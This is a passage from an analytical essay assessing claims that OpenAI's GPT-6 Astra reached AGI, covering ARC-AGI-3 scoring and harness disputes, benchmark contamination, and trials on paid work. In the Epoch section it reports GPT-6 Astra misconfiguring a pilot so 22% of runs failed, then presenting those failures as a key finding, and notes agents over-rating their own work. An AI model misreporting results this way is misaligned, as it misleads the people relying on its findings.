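level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides the human number of actions by the model's and squares the result, which heavily penalises trial and error. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A model can score above 100% on a level, up to a maximum of 115%.

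Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, with a human figure of 10 actions for each. A model completes each of the first three levels in 10 actions, needs 20 for the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It earns 0.25 of the fourth level's weight, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or 47%.

The human standard is higher than it looks because it counts only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score is above that, but it comes from the hidden games, which may differ in difficulty.

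In another respect, the scoring is lenient toward machines. It counts only moves in the game as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. Human players were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

### Two harnesses, two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. Astra's results followed in September and depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls the model's input and what information is kept between moves.

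ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes from move to move, but it has to select what to write down. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses "compaction", which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

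ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Four of those results appear here with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
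| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. A model using no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. Oddly, Astra did twice as well on the standard harness with no effort as with low effort. Perhaps it reasoned more in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

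OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two problems found when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that a test without these settings understates what its customers get, because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT.

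The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. The volunteers in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from the previous move, and they would surely have done worse if they had forgotten it each time and had only their notes.

ARC Prize replies that a common interface is the only way to compare companies' models on equal terms. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs. It has seen a harness built at Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but leave it at 0% on another. The harness's developers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, and the model could not find one for the others.

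Chollet's position is between the two. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The 99.9% is legitimate by those criteria, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The adapter score is the better guide to what a developer can get out of Astra, while the standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

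Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a table, and notes in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in two months.

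By November, which company was ahead could depend on the choice of harness. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better with the standard harness, scoring 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, slightly behind OpenAI's model.

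### What a near-perfect score shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. With adapters, ARC-AGI-3 has reached that point. Astra at maximum effort beat the human standard on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games.

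The foundation still says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules and a goal the player can always reach, whereas much of what people do has none of those features.

Researchers also disagree about which ability the scores reflect. ARC Prize designed the games to test reasoning and concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not what limited the models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance. If that is right, some of the improvement since March may come from models getting better at turning a grid of numbers into a picture.

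ARC Prize was less cautious when the scores were low. It introduced its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A failing score can show that AGI is absent even if a perfect score cannot show that it is present, because the two results can have very different likelihood ratios. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 in 100 systems with AGI would pass the games, and so would 40 in 100 very capable systems without it. Failing would then have a ratio of 0.08 (5 ÷ 60), which would cut a 20% chance of AGI to 2%. Passing would have a ratio of 2.4 (95 ÷ 40), which would raise the same 20% to 37%. Any test that a system can pass without being AGI will likewise provide stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. Astra's result therefore adds modest support for the claim, as well as removing a strong argument against it.

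### Four ways benchmarks mislead

**Leaked test items.** A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. It can benefit from this without memorising the answers. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the style of a public benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until it has covered almost every type of puzzle the test could contain. ARC Prize believes that this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

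In OpenAI's launch results, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, but Astra's perfect score on the old version did not mean it had mastered the skill.

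In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) recommends a stricter form of this method, which data scientists call out-of-time testing. Researchers pick a date, train a model only on material from before it, and give the model a problem that people solved later. One of his examples is whether a model could come up with something like Bitcoin from the papers that preceded it. Like Hassabis's proposal about general relativity, the test requires control over the training data. A cheaper option for outsiders is to wait for new problems to appear after a model is finished.

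**Choice of settings.** Developers choose many settings besides the harness. OpenAI says its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several levels of reasoning effort and reported the best. Picking the best of several noisy results makes a model look better than it is. If a model's true score were 70% at all six levels, and its results typically varied by about 3 points from run to run, the best of the six would average about 74%. On ARC-AGI-3 the effect was small, because all six of Astra's adapter scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

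**Selective reporting.** A company can also choose which results to publish. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, which is that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch while developers are still settling the details. He thinks companies should say what changed when they revise a figure.

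Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI also published several tests on which Astra lost. One was the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of benchmarks. Astra scored 61 in the firm's own tests, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1. Looking only at that index, or only at ARC-AGI-3, where Astra made an enormous leap, would give a misleading picture of its progress. Astra improved greatly at some things and got worse at others, including some customer-support and programming tasks.

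**Developer funding or access.** The best-known dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the group should have been more open about OpenAI's involvement. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from the company.

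When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power in its own test, and the two tests used different selections of problems, so the lower score does not prove cheating. But the affair made the 25% figure harder to trust. OpenAI now reports 97.6% for Astra on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest section.

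ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies. According to its testing policy, it names its donors, gives them no special access to the hidden games, and has three outside academics review its methods. It published Astra's lower score on launch day and declined to call the model AGI, even though OpenAI's announcement included warm praise from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt.

Keeping test items hidden and having outsiders rerun the tests are the two usual remedies, and they work on different problems:

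| Weakness | Hidden test items | Reruns by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Largely a cure, if the hidden tasks differ enough from the public ones | No help if the outsiders use the same leaked items |
| Choice of settings | No help: both of Astra's scores came from hidden games | A cure, if every model gets the same stated settings |
| Selective reporting | No help | A cure, if the outsiders choose the tests and publish every result |
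| Developer funding or access | A cure for access, if the developer never sees the items | A cure only if the outsiders do not depend on the developer |

Keeping test games hidden limits who can use them. *Schema* (2026) describes a system for exploring unknown environments that had to be tested on the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the hidden ones for general academic use. The hidden games are also not completely secret. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the games there and rely on the companies' agreements not to keep them.

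ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and hidden games, but its documents contradict each other on what gap is normal. The paper that introduced the benchmark says the public games are easier, while the testing policy says they are harder than the ones used for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones are consistent with the paper's description. Until the foundation resolves this contradiction, a suspicious gap will be hard to recognise.

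### An AGI score from human psychology

Even a perfectly run benchmark tests only the abilities its tasks require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover the full range of abilities, using the psychometric definition described earlier, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult. The paper divides general ability into ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system with AGI would score 100%.

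GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge. It got 4 points each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, and none for storing long-term memories. The tests for long-term memory storage include recalling the gist of a story and sticking to a user's corrections over time without a reminder.

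The project's website gives the same two scores, which are now more than a year old and do not directly measure Astra. Anyone can carry out the assessment, because it is a list of tasks to try rather than a fixed set of questions. That makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means two assessors could give the same model different scores.

Averaging the ten parts has also drawn criticism. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that it lets strength in one part make up for complete failure in another. A person who remembered nothing from one day to the next would struggle to hold most jobs, however good they were at mathematics.

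Fourati's alternative uses other kinds of average that are harsher on weak spots. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth:

- The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 = 82%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives 72%.
- The harmonic mean divides 10 by the sum of the reciprocals, 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10), which gives 50%.

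All three belong to one family, the generalised means. For *n* scores *s*, each raised to a power *p*, the formula is:

mean = (the sum of all *s*ᵖ ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which in this example comes to about 70%. By that measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. GPT-5's ordinary average on the figures he used is 58%.

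Fourati is right that an average can hide a gap, but his numbers are less reliable than they look. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 8%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 18% at best, but the two percentages measure different things, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

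The deeper disagreement is over whether one ability should be allowed to make up for another. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tests of each ability that a system could not pass by working around a weakness. The Provider Adapter, however, summarised long games for Astra, much as a person with a poor memory might keep a diary. Such an aid hides a defect if AGI refers to the model alone, but it is part of what we are judging if AGI refers to the whole system that a customer uses. Even then, an assessor would want to know whether, a month later, the system still remembered what it had learned, which a game of ARC-AGI-3 cannot show.

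### Tests that few people have run

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which organises research conferences on AGI, compared the model with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists tests including Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

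The society had no results for Astra on the imitation game or the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, and cited evidence from earlier GPT models for both. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 was unusual in having an independent result for Astra itself. The society warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of OpenAI's other systems.

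One of the tests in the comparison comes from a bet. In December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks and on a deadline at the end of 2027. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. In brief, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
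2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.
7. Write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough to win an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
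10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

When Huang announced AGI in September, Marcus replied that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to these tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence. This objection is fair, because a system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, and three of them call for prizewinning work. Even a system that managed the other seven would have to succeed at one of those three, which hardly any human could do. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but failing would show little, because a system with ordinary human abilities would fail too. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite bias. Separate programs have already done some of this work, but a fair test of generality would require the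 *same* system to complete eight tasks.

Forrester, a consultancy, used its own criteria, published in August 2025: learning by itself, collaborating and building tools. It concluded that AGI is here but "just barely competent". Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but Forrester applied them loosely. It counts what Astra learned during a game as self-learning, though it concedes that the learning "dies with the run". As evidence of tool-building, it cites software Astra wrote while playing, and mentions this alongside the 62.7% score. ARC Prize saw Astra write that software in a different harness from the one used for the score, one that gave the model a place to run code.

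In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, designed so that developers could not prepare for it. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days and does not reveal it in advance. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The assignment might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

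Because the judge can choose anything, the developer cannot tune a model to the questions. The test also covers learning on the job, which most benchmarks leave out. But Ng did not say how many assignments a system would have to pass. An AI that could do 80% of such assignments as well as a professional would have a 33% chance of passing five chosen at random (0.8⁵), but only about a 1% chance of passing twenty. Twenty assignments of several days each, with skilled people doing the same work for comparison, would cost far more than running a benchmark. Ng published the idea without testing it, and nobody appears to have reported a trial since.

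## Trials on paid work

Nobody has yet run Ng's test, but several groups have run shorter trials on work that employers or clients normally pay for. These trials bear directly on the economic definition of AGI, and their results are available before the labour market reacts. The results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in one trial and 2.5% of the projects in another.

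### Work at Epoch AI

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the daily business of Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath. Epoch chose the tasks and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

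*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how an earlier round of the study was scored, which shows what the percentages mean. Epoch's graders used a checklist of what they would look for in a colleague's work. A score of 65% means that the model satisfied 65% of the items, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The items differ in difficulty, so 65% does not mean that a model is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected all of these pieces of work, or sent them back for revision, if an employee had submitted them.

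That round covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. GPT-6 Astra made one of the worst errors. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, made a chart too crowded to read easily.

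The November round showed similar weaknesses. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two of the Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, though not of an employee.

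Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains the uniform failure. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them leaves mostly tasks that models fail. Epoch is also a small research group whose work is unlike most people's. Even so, a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should be able to do some of an office researcher's regular tasks without help, so the result counts against the September claim under the Charter's definition.

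### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video animation, audio production and game development. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI from 240 projects that clients had already paid people to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work in 23 fields, worth over $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

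An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with a professional's work on the same project. The agent succeeds only if its version is at least as good, and it gets no partial credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 was next at 8.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. All three models are older than Astra, so these scores cannot settle whether Astra was AGI, but they show how quickly such results go out of date.

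Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The newer agents worked on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, except for Fable 5, which had $150, or three-quarters of what the median client paid a person.

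Many of the failures would be easy to miss. One brief was for a new version of an engagement ring. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier attempts, but the evaluators noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another brief was for a bathroom design with realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

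The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by having an AI agent do the grading. It adjusted this automated judge to match the human pass rate of 3.3% on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human evaluators passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, but it overstated how much freelance work AI could do by a factor of two to three. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

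Even people could not be expected to score 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project, and the evaluators always preferred one version to the other, the second freelancer would win about half the time. An AI with ordinary professional ability might therefore score around 50%, or somewhat higher once ties count as successes. Fable 5 scored well below that.

### GDPval and the choice of tasks

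OpenAI published its own trial, GDPval, in September 2025. It chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy and asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their work. Other professionals compared the AI's output with an expert's without knowing which was which. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* treats this as parity with experts, but notes that the effects on the economy were still muted.

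On the Remote Labor Index, the same model succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Both trials test whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks tend to involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and the person who writes the task supplies the background. Freelance clients often want videos, 3D models or audio, which an agent has to make in specialist software.

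Neither trial is a fair sample of all work, because in most jobs somebody first has to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both trials in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to GDPval for a different reason. It argues that fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI will matter much more in some fields than in others and many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but poor for testing a claim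 about *most* economically valuable work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, despite doing badly at software engineering, but was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 at Epoch, which shows how much rankings depend on the tasks.

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval. Under professional work, the company listed 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for the previous model, along with 50.0% on its own design tasks and 40.9% on its own data-science tasks. These scores do not support a claim that Astra can do most office work. They could understate how much it can do, because OpenAI may have picked hard tasks to leave room for improvement.

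The result of a trial depends as much on the pass mark as on the tasks. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) describes a trial in which AI models' output on work tasks was only "minimally sufficient" most of the time. An employer might accept such work in an internal memo but reject it in a report to a client.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in units of human working time. It has skilled people do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

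METR gets these figures by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person a full working day, 80% on a two-hour task, and 95% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A headline that AI can do a day's work would omit the 50% failure rate on tasks of that length.

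The first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The test's tasks are becoming too short to measure the best agents well. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

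In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check but weaker results where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI for METR, the models produced nothing that its staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates the newest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

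Statisticians and other outsiders have checked how reliable the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

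A bigger problem for the AGI claim is that horizons on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extends METR's trend to recent models and compares the results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extended horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios include any error in extending the trend, so the true gap could be smaller, but only an enormous error would remove it.

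The method may not work outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not decline for projects that took people longer. The agents failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that take people a long time. A statement such as "this model can do eight-hour tasks" has no clear meaning for such work.

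### Why a high task score can mean a low project score

Most trials score tasks separately, but the tasks in a job usually depend on one another. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that looks almost perfect on the steps would fail nearly two projects in three. Small differences in reliability become very large over a long project:

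| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes results consistent with this. Agents completed 26.2% of tasks. They could often answer a single finance question but went wrong when they had to gather the data, check their work and turn the answer into a report.

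The calculation is too pessimistic if agents can find and fix their mistakes. A model that catches and fixes four out of five errors before moving on has an effective error rate of 1% per step, so its chance of finishing the 20-step project rises from 36% to 82%. The original time-horizon paper attributed much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index also helped correct mistakes.

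Mistakes may also cluster in certain projects. If a model fails mainly on projects where it starts from a wrong interpretation of the task, it will complete more of the others without an error. In the extreme case, all the mistakes would fall in the same 5% of projects and the other 95% would succeed.

But agents can fix only the errors they detect. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra did not detect that its own setup was faulty and based a conclusion on it. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' assessments of their own work were too optimistic, so it used a separate reviewer.

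The other reply is that people fail too. Someone who got each step right 95% of the time and never checked their work would also finish only 36% of the projects. METR's figures somewhat understate AI's ability relative to people's, because METR bases the human time for a task only on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction is real but small next to the gap Naam describes. The best comparison would give a person and an AI the same project, with the same time to check it, and count the failures of both.

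### Randomised trials of AI help

Companies often cite how much faster their staff work with AI. A randomised trial is a better way to measure this, because researchers decide at random who uses AI and on which tasks, so enthusiasts cannot choose only the jobs where it helps.

In the best-known trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source software projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The models used are now very old and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the slowdown may not apply to current models or other developers. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant. If skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI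 speeds them up, an executive's impression that a model works like a colleague is weak evidence.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. The method had also become less reliable, because many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, since the missing tasks were likely the ones where AI helped most.

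Earlier, larger trials inside companies had found a benefit. In experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that those with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. This is compatible with METR's first result, because the companies' trials counted finished tasks, which may have been smaller, and included many less experienced people.

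In a newer design, no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work on which models do best.

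None of these trials tests whether AI can do the job alone. A tool can be valuable because it makes people faster, as spreadsheets did for accountants, and still need a person to use it. The Charter's definition requires a "highly autonomous" system, so even a large speed-up is only indirect evidence of AGI.

### What the trials leave out

Almost everything in these trials happens on a computer, so a nurse, an electrician or a primary-school teacher could learn very little from the Remote Labor Index about whether AI can do their job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, defines AGI for his purposes as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer". He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among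 many. Even on this narrower definition, he judges Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because in many tasks some parts still fall well below human level.

The trials also leave out the consequences of bad work. A freelancer who passed off a generated picture as a view of a finished 3D design could lose the fee and future clients. A surveyor or an auditor who signs a report may have to answer for it in court. When an AI agent does bad work, somebody else has to take responsibility, and that person will want to check the work first. None of the scores include the cost of checking.

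Employment also lasts much longer than a trial. The ORGWorld benchmark goes further than most by simulating nine-hour workdays in which an agent's responsibilities change and it must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. If each day were an independent attempt, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). After a bad day at work, people remember what went wrong and what their manager said about it. A simulation of separate days cannot show whether an agent would get better at the job over six months.

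Work that nobody can grade reliably is the hardest to include in a trial. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing or a manager hired the right person, and experts may still disagree then. Leaving such work out probably makes the models look better than they are. Developers train them by rewarding success, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a test. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-grade tasks to remain difficult to establish.

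## Results that can be checked without access to the model

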